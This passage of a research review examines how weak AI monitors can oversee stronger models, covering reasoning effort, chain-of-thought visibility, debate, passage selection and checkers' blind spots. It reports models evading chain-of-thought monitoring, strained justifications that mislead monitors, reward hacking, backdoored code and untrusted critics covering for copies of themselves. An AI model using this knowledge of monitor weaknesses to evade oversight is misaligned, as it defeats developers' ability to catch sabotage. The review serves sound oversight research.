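If the strong monitor stays at low effort, extra thinking by the weak one closes half of the 0.30 gap between them. The same improvement closes about 38% of the 0.40 gap to the strong monitor at its best. If both monitors think for longer, the gap between them shrinks only from 0.30 to 0.25, or by 17%. Anyone claiming that thinking time can substitute for a stronger monitor would need to use the first comparison and state the cost of running both monitors. Longer reasoning uses up some of the savings from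 choosing a small model, but a weak model remains easier to trust however long it thinks, which is the other reason to choose one.

Apollo Research found that reasoning clearly helps small monitors but helps most frontier monitors little, which suggests that the gap narrows when both kinds reason. It would probably not close, since GPT-5 misjudged some runs in METR's test even at its high reasoning setting.

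OpenAI also tested monitors that could read only the chain of thought, only the actions and answer, or everything. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only actions and answers, which agrees with METR's results for visible reasoning. In a comparison built around o4-mini, a small reasoning model, more thinking time raised the monitor's scores faster when it could read the chain of thought.

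A likely reason is that more thinking can only help a monitor find evidence that is already in the text. A monitor that sees only the answer may soon have checked everything, whereas a long chain of thought gives it more to check and connect. If so, thinking time helps most when the monitor can also see the reasoning, and a company that withholds the reasoning can't make up for it by giving the monitor longer to think.

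OpenAI doesn't make clear whether o4-mini was the monitor or the monitored model, which affects what the result implies about the capability gap. If o4-mini was monitoring GPT-5 Thinking, the steeper rise occurred with a monitor weaker than the model it watched. If o4-mini was the monitored model, some of its monitors may have been stronger than it was.

The main comparison also can't separate the effect of the monitor's absolute ability from that of the capability gap, because GPT-5 Thinking is the only monitored model. OpenAI doesn't express the gap as a difference or ratio either. The results show that weak monitors benefit from thinking, but a developer couldn't use these results to work out how much thinking would offset, say, a fourfold gap in time horizon.

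### A smaller model that thinks for longer

OpenAI also found that longer chains of thought from the monitored model are generally easier to monitor. Models are usually more capable when they think for longer, so detection improves even as the gap between the model and a given monitor widens. METR's test found the opposite trend with monitors that couldn't read the reasoning.

A larger model seems likely to be harder to monitor than an equally capable smaller one, because it does more computation for each word it writes. More of its thinking can therefore take place in its internal activations, which a monitor that only reads text can't see. But a small model may not use its chain of thought well, which could make it the harder one to monitor.

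OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute, the computation used in initial training, spanned two orders of magnitude. It then trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same mathematical, scientific and coding tasks. The researchers ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at matched capability. They measured capability as the average pass rate on three sets of difficult questions, GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and CodeForces.

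A developer who planned to run a large model at low effort could generally get similar capability and better monitorability by running a smaller model at higher effort. This takes more computation, which could instead be used to let the large model think for longer. The large model would then be slightly more capable than the small one but much harder to monitor. OpenAI calls what the developer gives up by choosing the small model a monitorability tax. The next table illustrates the choice with invented figures, for a monitor whose own pass rate is 40%.

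| Monitored model | Pass rate | Gap to the monitor | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, little thinking | 60% | 20 points | 0.45 |
| Large, more thinking | 66% | 26 points | 0.55 |
| Small, much more thinking | 62% | 22 points | 0.65 |

The model with the narrowest gap has the worst score here. A forecast based only on the gap would rank the models incorrectly because it ignores how much of its thinking each model writes out. If OpenAI's result holds up, two models with the same pass rate, and so the same gap to any monitor, can differ considerably in how easy they are to monitor.

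The evidence for this is limited. OpenAI trained each model in the family only once, and the medium-sized one departed noticeably from the pattern of the others, which could be chance variation between training runs. The capability tests also resemble the training tasks, so the small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. The small model may also take longer to finish, and OpenAI's comparison did not account for that extra time.

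Reinforcement learning affected monitorability less than model size did in these tests. Monitorability rose during the early steps of two of OpenAI's frontier training runs and then changed little. OpenAI treats these runs as two data points and warns that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability.

To get more reasoning from a model that had already answered, the researchers also asked it a follow-up question about the property being monitored, such as whether it had used the hint, and gave the monitor the new chain of thought. This improved monitorability on average across four OpenAI reasoning models, especially when the model had originally thought little. Repeating the question helped further. The monitor gained less when it saw only the follow-up answers, which suggests that the models revealed more in their reasoning than they told the user. OpenAI calls these results preliminary,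 and a model trying to deceive its monitor might respond differently to the questions.

### Legible reasoning or a skilled reader?

The usual definition of monitorability combines a model's ability to write clear and honest reasoning with a monitor's ability to understand and report on it. The researchers who reran the coding tasks object that a low score can therefore mean either that the reasoning contains no evidence or that the monitor missed it. They consider the monitor a substantial source of error.

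*Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It* states the same division formally. Successful monitoring requires that the chain of thought carry enough information about the property, and that the monitor be able to extract it. Leaving false alarms aside, one can write the catch rate as

$$c = r \times x$$

where *r* is the share of bad runs whose reasoning contains usable evidence and *x* is the chance that the monitor recognises that evidence. A catch rate of 48% could come from *r* = 0.6 and *x* = 0.8, or from *r* = 0.8 and *x* = 0.6. In the first case, even a perfect monitor would catch only 60%. In the second it would catch 80%, so a developer would gain much more by improving the monitor.

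OpenAI describes monitorability as depending on both the monitor and the monitored model. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, which tracks the monitorability score during reinforcement learning, instead treats it as intrinsic to the monitored model, but also says that the score holds "with respect to the applied monitor". The study uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as its main monitor and Qwen3-30B-A3B as a check. Agreement between the two makes a result less likely to be a quirk of one monitor, but they come from the same developer and are similar in size, so they could easily miss the same things.

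OpenAI's experiments can only partly separate the two factors. When every monitor reads GPT-5 Thinking's work, *r* is the same for all of them, so any difference in catch rate must come from the monitors. The finding that better monitors and longer thinking help is sound in this respect. The overall level of the scores is harder to interpret, because even the best monitor may be missing evidence.

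Comparisons between monitored models are more exposed to the problem. With a single monitor, a model whose reasoning is hard to follow looks the same as one whose reasoning leaves things out. Scores from a second, stronger monitor can tell them apart, as in this invented case:

| Monitored model | Weak monitor | Strong monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, complete reasoning | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Complete reasoning that is hard to follow | 0.35 | 0.73 |
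| Clear reasoning with gaps | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The weak monitor gives the last two models the same score. With the strong monitor, the model that is hard to follow scores almost as high as the clear one, while the model with gaps still scores lower. Comparing many monitors on one model fills in a row of such a table, and comparing many models with one monitor fills in a column. To separate legibility from monitor skill, researchers need the whole table, and ideally several levels of monitor effort too. If a score stopped rising even with stronger monitors and more thinking time, the most plausible explanation would be missing evidence.

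Another problem with the intervention evaluations is that they can count only questions on which the hint reliably changes the model's answer, and these differ from model to model. When the same critics ran the hint test on three small DeepSeek models, on average between 3% and 24% of the questions in a set qualified. Two models can therefore get different scores partly because the monitor judged them on different questions.

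### GPT-6 Astra and later models

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The measurements behind this comparison show the confound in practice.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company used the evaluation suite from Guan and colleagues, plus three more environments, and had GPT-5.6 Sol monitor both itself and the more capable Astra at a fairly high reasoning effort. Even if Astra's reasoning were as informative as Sol's, part of the difference between their results could come from the capability gap or from Sol's familiarity with its own way of writing.

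Several details suggest that most of the difference lies in Astra's reasoning. Astra writes shorter chains of thought, and its disadvantage narrows when OpenAI compares longer chains of equal length. Astra also scores higher than Sol when the monitor sees only actions and answers, which would be surprising if the problem were that the monitor couldn't follow a stronger model. OpenAI's staff read individual cases and found that Astra's explanations sometimes omitted what had influenced an answer, so a better monitor would have had little more evidence to use in those cases.

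But the same reading also revealed errors by the monitor and the grader. On one set of coding tasks, Sol scored lower partly because the monitor mistook its innocent but odd-looking work for cheating. On another set, the monitor and the grader disagreed about which file operation needed the user's permission. Both problems made Astra look somewhat better by comparison, so correcting them would widen Astra's overall disadvantage. Errors in other tasks may favour Sol. Testing both models with a monitor from another developer would show how much of the difference depends on using Sol as the monitor.

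One way to avoid the confound is to measure the monitored model without a monitor. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (November 2026) used two such proxies for monitorability, how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought looks like. Base models that predicted text better could do more without written reasoning, as could models with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The team concludes that models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

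A weak monitor can't distort these proxies, but they don't measure detection. A model that could solve a task silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can control its reasoning may not use that ability. The findings about reinforcement learning are consistent with the earlier result from two training runs, since a model can gain control over its reasoning before its monitorability score falls.

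A newer model seems to continue the trend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. In his reading, monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The evasion tests measure what a model can do when it tries to avoid detection, so their results can't be plotted on the same curve as Guan and colleagues' scores for ordinary behaviour.

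## Changing what a weak monitor is shown

More thinking time helps a weak monitor analyze a transcript better. A developer can also change what the monitor reads by hiding part of the transcript, selecting the passages that matter, or replacing the transcript with other models' arguments about what happened. These changes leave the monitor as weak as before, and as easy to trust. Researchers disagree about whether weak or strong monitors benefit more from such changes.

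### Debate in place of the transcript

*No One Monitor Fits All* (ICLR 2026) compares five models as monitors, using five strategies on two types of agent task. In direct monitoring, the monitor only reads the transcript, while other strategies use interrogation or debate. One type of task involves reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of its success.

The most unusual strategy is blind debate. Two debaters argue over the agent's behaviour, and the judge, which acts as the monitor, sees only their arguments, not the transcript. The judge has less to read and isn't exposed to the agent's own account, but it can't check the debaters' claims. If one debater invents an incriminating detail, the judge depends on the other to object.

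Blind debate had the best average result across the five models, but the benefit varied a lot. GPT-5 needed only direct monitoring. GPT-4o's AUROC rose by 0.31 with blind debate, while GPT-4o-mini improved less with every strategy. According to the study, these strategies help stronger monitors more, and a monitor needs a certain level of ability to benefit.

The results for these three models suggest that moderately capable monitors benefit most. GPT-5 was good enough without help. GPT-4o must have started at an AUROC of 0.69 or below, since the maximum is 1, so it had plenty of room to improve. GPT-4o-mini presumably had at least as much room, so a lack of room can't explain its smaller gains.

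*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looks more closely at why some judges fail to benefit. In its version, the stronger model writes a solution to a problem, a second copy acts as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments. The errors are unintentional. The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, compared with a version without the critic.

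| Task | Stronger model (problems solved) | Judge (problems solved) | Gap in points | Gain from the critic in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 8.5 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 8.7 | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 31.7 | +15.7 |
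| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 50.0 | +14.0 |

The capability gap doesn't predict which judges benefit from a critic. Two pairs had almost the same gap on code, but the critic clearly helped in only one of them. Even that gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In both cases where the critic failed to help, it was the better problem-solver but no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also largely stopped checking. gpt-oss-20B had done its own verification in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one. Because the two conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more.

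*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of the same work, describes the result as a capability threshold. On code, the threshold would lie between judge solve rates of 59% and 65%. But Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the harder logic problems and still benefited, so no single solve rate can serve as the threshold across tasks.

A single critique worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals. The judge was in effect getting a second opinion from a stronger model that was honestly trying to help. A company couldn't assume that an untrusted critic was doing the same, because it might cover for a copy of itself.

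Other evidence on debate is similarly mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about science and technology. Human judges without relevant expertise improved from 41% to 58% accuracy. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. The humans gained most even though they were among the judges furthest behind the debaters, so a wide capability gap doesn't by itself stop a judge from benefiting from debate.

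### When the agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

Blind debate may work partly because it hides the agent's reasoning. *No One Monitor Fits All* reports that this reasoning could mislead judges on the reward-hacking tasks. METR and OpenAI, however, found that monitors do better when they can read the chain of thought. These findings can both be true if the reasoning usually reveals what the agent is doing but sometimes persuades the monitor that the behavior is acceptable.

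Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, observed this persuasion directly. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to behave in certain ways, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and wrote increasingly strained justifications for doing so. The monitor was the original version of the same model. It caught some violations when it saw only the answer but approved them when it also saw the reasoning. The number of such violations rose during training in all five settings.

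That rise is partly because a model that breaks the principles more often gives the monitor more violations to excuse. But when Howe and Carroll used a more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the reasoning misled it in at most two of 60 cases at any stage. The small monitor had started from the same model as the one it watched, so a monitor can be misled by bad reasoning even without a large capability gap. Howe and Carroll didn't count the cases in which reading the reasoning helped, so we can't tell from their figures whether the monitor would have done better overall without it.

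Context from other sources can also mislead stronger monitors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked monitors to find errors in solutions to hard physics problems. When the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as known to be correct, Fable 5, a frontier model, flagged 19% of these solutions, down from 83%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 27%, down from 84%. Both models had good reason to believe the researchers, much more than a monitor has to believe the agent it is checking.

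### One model selects, another scores

Some of the reasoning may reveal misbehaviour and some may mislead, so the monitor might do best if it sees only part of it. A 2026 study of how access to information affects LLM monitors tested this in three environments: long personal-assistant tasks from SHADE-Arena, machine-learning engineering, and short programming problems. The monitored models sometimes had a harmful side task. Some monitors saw only the actions, some only the reasoning, and some both.

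The researchers also split the monitor's work between an "extractor" and an "evaluator". The extractor reads the whole transcript and picks out the passages that best support its suspicions. The evaluator then scores those passages, seeing only them and the main task. This arrangement did best in seven of eight combinations of monitor and test setting. Showing the monitor only the actions was never the best method and was the worst in five of the eight, so selecting from the reasoning worked much better than withholding all of it.

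The researchers' reading of the transcripts suggests that this happened because agents were often open about their side tasks, which led monitors to assume that the user had asked for them. The monitors assumed this even though they also had the user's full instructions. An evaluator that sees a few passages beside the main task probably notices the mismatch more easily.

The gains were largest on the programming problems. The next table shows how many percentage points the split added to the catch rate at a 1% false positive rate, across five reasoning models. The baseline is GPT-4.1-mini's best result with any of four simpler methods, chosen separately for each group of cases.

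| Extractor | Evaluator | Gain on all side tasks | Gain on subtle side tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 16.8 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | 31.5 | 39 |

The 31.5-point improvement therefore depends on having a stronger model, GPT-4.1, give every final score. It shows that a developer can use a stronger monitor sparingly, because GPT-4.1 reads only short excerpts and adds little to the cost. GPT-4.1-mini gained 16.8 points when it filled both roles, which is evidence that a weak monitor can succeed without a stronger one. Upgrading the evaluator added the other 14.7 points. A comparison with GPT-4.1 reading every transcript in full would show how much detection, if any, is lost with the cheaper arrangement.

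The distinction matters most when the developer chose a weak monitor because it is easier to trust. If GPT-4.1 is also trusted, the split saves money and raises no new problem. If the only stronger model available is untrusted, it could clear sabotage as the evaluator by giving it a low score. If the roles were reversed, the trusted weak model would give the score, but the untrusted extractor could leave out the incriminating passages.

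Even an honest extractor limits what the evaluator can catch. If it passes on the incriminating passage in 70% of bad runs, a better evaluator can catch few of the other 30%. In SHADE-Arena, the extractor relatively often left out the most suspicious passages because it judged the side task harmless. Weak monitors in METR's test made much the same mistake. Splitting the work between two models helps with this only if the extractor still selects passages that it would itself label harmless.

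*Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that dividing a transcript in the right way can let weaker models monitor stronger ones.

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested a similar split on long transcripts with seven Claude models. One stage lists the relevant facts in neutral terms and the other judges them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) all at once, it gave bad and innocent runs almost the same average suspicion score. With the split, the gap between the averages was more than 1.5 points on a 1-to-5 scale for most of the four kinds of violation. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, got better at checking whether the agent had ignored an explicit restriction, but improved little on violations that required more complex reasoning to detect.

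The researchers had written separate extraction instructions for each kind of violation, specifying what sort of fact to look for. A company searching for unknown kinds of sabotage would not have this advantage. Some of the improvement also came from fewer refusals rather than better reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to assess 80% or more of the transcripts for one kind of violation, apparently mistaking the request for one to help commit the violation, and the neutral wording avoided this.

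### An even shift or a change of slope

An aid could help every monitor equally, which would improve detection at every capability gap, but detection would still fall just as fast as the gap widened. Or it could help some monitors more than others, which would change how steeply detection falls.

The choice of metric can obscure the difference. Suppose a monitor's scores for innocent and bad runs each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the two averages lie *d* standard deviations apart. Then

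$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad C(0.01) = \Phi(d - 2.33)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, and *C*(0.01) is the catch rate at a 1% false positive rate. An aid that adds exactly 1 to *d* for three invented monitors has these effects:

| Monitor | *d* | AUROC | Catch rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
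| Weak | 0 → 1 | 0.50 → 0.76 | 1% → 9% |
| Middling | 1 → 2 | 0.76 → 0.92 | 9% → 37% |
| Strong | 2 → 3 | 0.92 → 0.98 | 37% → 75% |

The same aid appears to help the weak monitor more when measured by AUROC, but the strong monitor more when measured by catch rate, so claims about which monitor benefits more mean little without the metric.

Debate still seems to make detection fall more steeply as the monitor weakens. If it had helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini equally, the weaker monitor should have gained more AUROC, unless it started well below chance. It gained less, so debate probably widened the difference between the two.

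Selecting passages seems to have the opposite effect. In every setting the information-access study tested, it helped GPT-4.1-mini more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with reading the whole transcript. The study's metric gives extra weight to low false positive rates, so the size of the gains is hard to interpret, but the order of the methods is clearer. In SHADE-Arena, GPT-4.1-mini did best with selected passages, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with the whole transcript. If that reversal is real, selecting passages doesn't affect both monitors equally, but a single reversal could be chance.

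These findings conflict less than they seem to. Removing misleading text helps most where that text does the most harm, while debate requires a judge to weigh competing claims, which weak models do badly. GPT-4.1-mini is also newer and generally stronger than GPT-4o-mini, so it may be above a capability threshold that GPT-4o-mini doesn't reach. Claude Haiku 3.5's small gains also suggest such a threshold. If there is one, selection would slow the decline in detection for moderately weak monitors but do little for the weakest.

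Giving the monitor a reference answer slows the decline in detection much more, but only for some errors. In the physics test by Yeadon and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-32B was close to guessing without the correct answer, and Fable 5 did far better. With it, Qwen3-32B caught 96% of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer and Fable 5 caught 99%, because they could compare the two answers. The reference answer did not detectably help on 24 solutions that had a right answer but a faulty step. Backdoored code that passes its visible tests is more like those 24 solutions.

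*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied a model that was trained on a judge's verdicts and could learn to exploit them. When the judge saw the model's answer and one critique, the verdicts of a deliberately weakened judge deteriorated much faster than those of the standard judge. When the weakened judge also saw the model's rebuttal, its verdicts started out less accurate than the standard judge's with the critique alone, but deteriorated at about the same rate. The rebuttal apparently slowed the weakened judge's decline, although rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' tests, where no model was being trained against the judge.

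The information-access study also varied the monitored model by comparing reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same underlying model. Monitors that read only the chain of thought caught 62% of the subtle side tasks by the non-reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 20% of those by the reasoning version. The monitors gave unusually low suspicion scores to the non-reasoning version's innocent transcripts, which made its side tasks easier to distinguish. The more capable reasoning version had therefore seemed harder to monitor, but better selection of what the monitor saw reversed this. When the researchers used the best method for each version, the reasoning version was easier to catch in all four comparisons, though these involved only two pairs of models.

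## Checking honest mistakes by weaker and stronger models

In most experiments so far, researchers told or trained the monitored model to misbehave. If detection gets worse as that model gets stronger, better concealment is the obvious explanation, but part of the effect might be that a stronger model's honest mistakes are also harder to spot. Studies of how well models check each other's answers, mostly on mathematics and exam-style questions, provide a comparison without deliberate concealment.

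### Fifteen models check each other's answers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 64 answers per problem. The researchers measured a model's capability by the share of its answers that were correct, and a problem's easiness by the average share of correct answers across all models.

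The model that judges the answers, here called the checker, acts as the monitor. It sees the problem and the author's full working but not the correct answer, and it reasons before giving a verdict. Rejecting a wrong answer counts as a catch, and rejecting a right one counts as a false positive.

In most pairings, checkers accepted more than 70% of right answers, and close to 100% when a strong model had written them. They rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers when stronger models had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The trend was similar in all three subjects and for nearly all checkers, including two that reason at length.

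Strong models fail mainly on hard problems, which could produce such a trend on its own, so Zhou and colleagues compared wrong answers only on problems that every model that wrote answers had got wrong at least once. The difference seems to come from the kind of mistake. They used GPT-4.1-mini to review 98,782 wrong answers, and it found fewer self-contradictions, basic slips and missing final answers in those from stronger models.

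In one problem, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the chance that the sum is even. The answer is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then contradicted itself and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction and worked out the right answer itself. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, but the rest of its working was consistent and led to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, although it had solved the same problem when checking the weaker model.

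The older agents in METR's test similarly revealed the side task by mentioning it openly. Carelessness makes a weak model easier to monitor, whether or not it has anything to hide.

### Why the fall is probably smaller than it looks

The catch rate fell from 68% to 17% partly because checkers accepted more of a strong author's answers, whether right or wrong, which also lowered the false positive rate. Suppose that Qwen2.5-72B accepted 90% of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers and 99% of Qwen3-32B's. These figures are invented but fit the general pattern. If the checker's underlying scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, setting a separate threshold for each author to allow 5% false positives would give catch rates of about 54% for Llama-3.1-8B and 39% for Qwen3-32B. The catch rate would then fall by 15 points instead of 51.

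The two Qwen models also come from the same developer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models and found that checking helps less when the model being checked and the model checking it give more similar answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, but the two may still share tendencies that made Qwen3-32B's mistakes harder for Qwen2.5-72B to detect.

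Errors in the answer key would also exaggerate the trend. Strong models are the most likely to give a correct answer that the key marks wrong, and a good checker would rightly accept it.

### Where a stronger checker stops helping

Models that solved more problems were generally better checkers. Zhou and colleagues scored each checker by averaging the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected, so random guessing scores 0.5. On problems of medium difficulty, this score rose steadily with the checker's solving ability, and the correlations were above 0.9.

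On hard mathematical problems, checking scores soon levelled off at around 0.65 as solving ability rose, so even a much better solver could gain little. On problems that 20% to 30% of attempts got right, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both scored about 0.7 as checkers. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B solved nearly everything, but their checking scores still differed by about 0.1. A model that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle error in a solution it is checking.

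Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B by discarding the answers each one rejected and measuring how much the share of right answers rose. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy and very hard problems, and when a strong model had written the answers. In those cases, neither checker raised the share by more than about 10 percentage points.

Some of this is arithmetic, because a perfect checker can add only 5 percentage points of accuracy if the author is already right 95% of the time. But the two checkers' catch rates also converged as authors got stronger, and the author's accuracy doesn't cap the catch rate. On reasoning questions answered by the strongest author, both checkers rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did.

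If monitoring for sabotage worked the same way, upgrading a weak monitor would help least where the monitored model is strongest. The result may not extend to current models, though, because GPT-4o is old and was a much worse monitor than GPT-5 in METR's test.

Stronger checkers may also differ from weaker ones mainly in how well they recognise correct work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small models could detect most reasoning errors in proofs when given a varied set of prompts. However, prompts that made them good at finding errors also made them reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

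### When the checker makes the same mistake

Checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. This can make them reject good work. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution. It also means that a wrong answer gets through if the checker arrives at the same one. For a checker that relies entirely on this method, the catch rate is

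$$c = 1 - (1 - q)\,m$$

where *q* is the chance that the checker solves a problem that the author got wrong, and *m* is the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both fail. With *q* at 0.4, the catch rate is 88% if *m* is 0.2 and 52% if *m* is 0.8.

By this formula, even a checker that never found the right answer would have to repeat the author's mistake 83% of the time to have a catch rate of only 17%. That seems unlikely for open-ended mathematical problems. Qwen2.5-72B probably often followed Qwen3-32B's working instead of solving the problem itself, much as it did with GPT-4o's answer about the primes.

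Models make the same mistakes more often on multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It compares how often the models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

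$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{k-1}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement, *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two accuracies, and *k* is the number of options per question. The adjustment matters because two accurate models agree on most questions just by answering correctly. If two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65.3%.

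| The models' 20 mistakes each | Same answer | Similarity (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same wrong options | 100% | 1 |
| Same questions, different wrong options | 80% | 0.42 |
| Unrelated | 65.3% | 0 |
| Entirely different questions | 60% | −0.15 |

The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two uncertain models that narrowly prefer different options still count as fairly similar.

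### Similar models make lenient judges

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' free-text answers to exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

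The judges generally accepted too many wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B did so regardless of how strong the model that wrote the answers was. Qwen2.5-72B was good at spotting weak models' errors but became similarly lenient with stronger models, which agrees with its behaviour in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Goel and colleagues attribute the change to stronger models being more similar to Qwen2.5-72B, but their results are correlations and can't establish the cause.

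Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. The mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if both were accurate overall.

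Each group contains models of roughly equal strength, so the trend applies to narrow capability gaps. If a monitor and the model it watches improve together, they may share more blind spots with every generation. Goel and colleagues expect inaccurate models to resemble capable ones less, so a much weaker monitor should share fewer blind spots, but it is also less skilled. Replacing it with a stronger monitor therefore adds skill but removes some independence. In Jha's tests on backdoored code, the gain in skill clearly mattered more, and better monitors agreed mainly because they detected the same backdoors.

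### Honest bugs in code

Models also miss many ordinary bugs. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a GPT model reviewing another model's code found 40.0% of the errors, and only 35.6% of the problems it reported were real. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tested eleven models and concluded that they don't.

Some model reviewers are too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that models may reject correct programs because they assume requirements that nobody stated or predict crashes without evidence. A reviewer's bias can also depend on who wrote the code. The models in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tended to overrate code by other models and underrate code by humans.

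These results are more about how often mistakes are caught than about how that rate changes with the strength of the model that made them. The mathematical results therefore remain the best evidence that a model's strength affects detection even when it isn't hiding its mistakes. This effect may not carry over to code, because monitors in the MIT backdoor game caught working backdoors by strong and weak models about equally often.

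### How well honest mistakes stand in for sabotage

A model doesn't choose its honest mistakes to escape notice, but a strong model's mistakes have still passed through a filter. Lu and colleagues found signs of self-checking in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% by the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. Self-checking should remove obvious errors first. The following invented figures show what this does to a checker that catches 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones:

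| Author | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Catch rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 10 | 76% | 12 |
| Strong | 4 | 8 | 43% | 6.8 |

The catch rate drops by 33 points, yet fewer errors get through because the strong author makes fewer of them. The same would not hold for sabotage, because a model trying to insert backdoors has no reason to insert fewer as it gets more capable. A lower catch rate would therefore let more of them through.

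A checker can often expose a wrong answer by solving the problem, but a backdoored program gives the right answer on every visible test. Similarly, some physics solutions in the test by Yeadon and colleagues had a right answer but a faulty step. Solving ability may therefore matter less for finding backdoors than Zhou and colleagues found it did for honest errors. But a backdoor needs code that serves no honest purpose, such as a special case for one odd input, and this may look more out of place than a plausible mistake.

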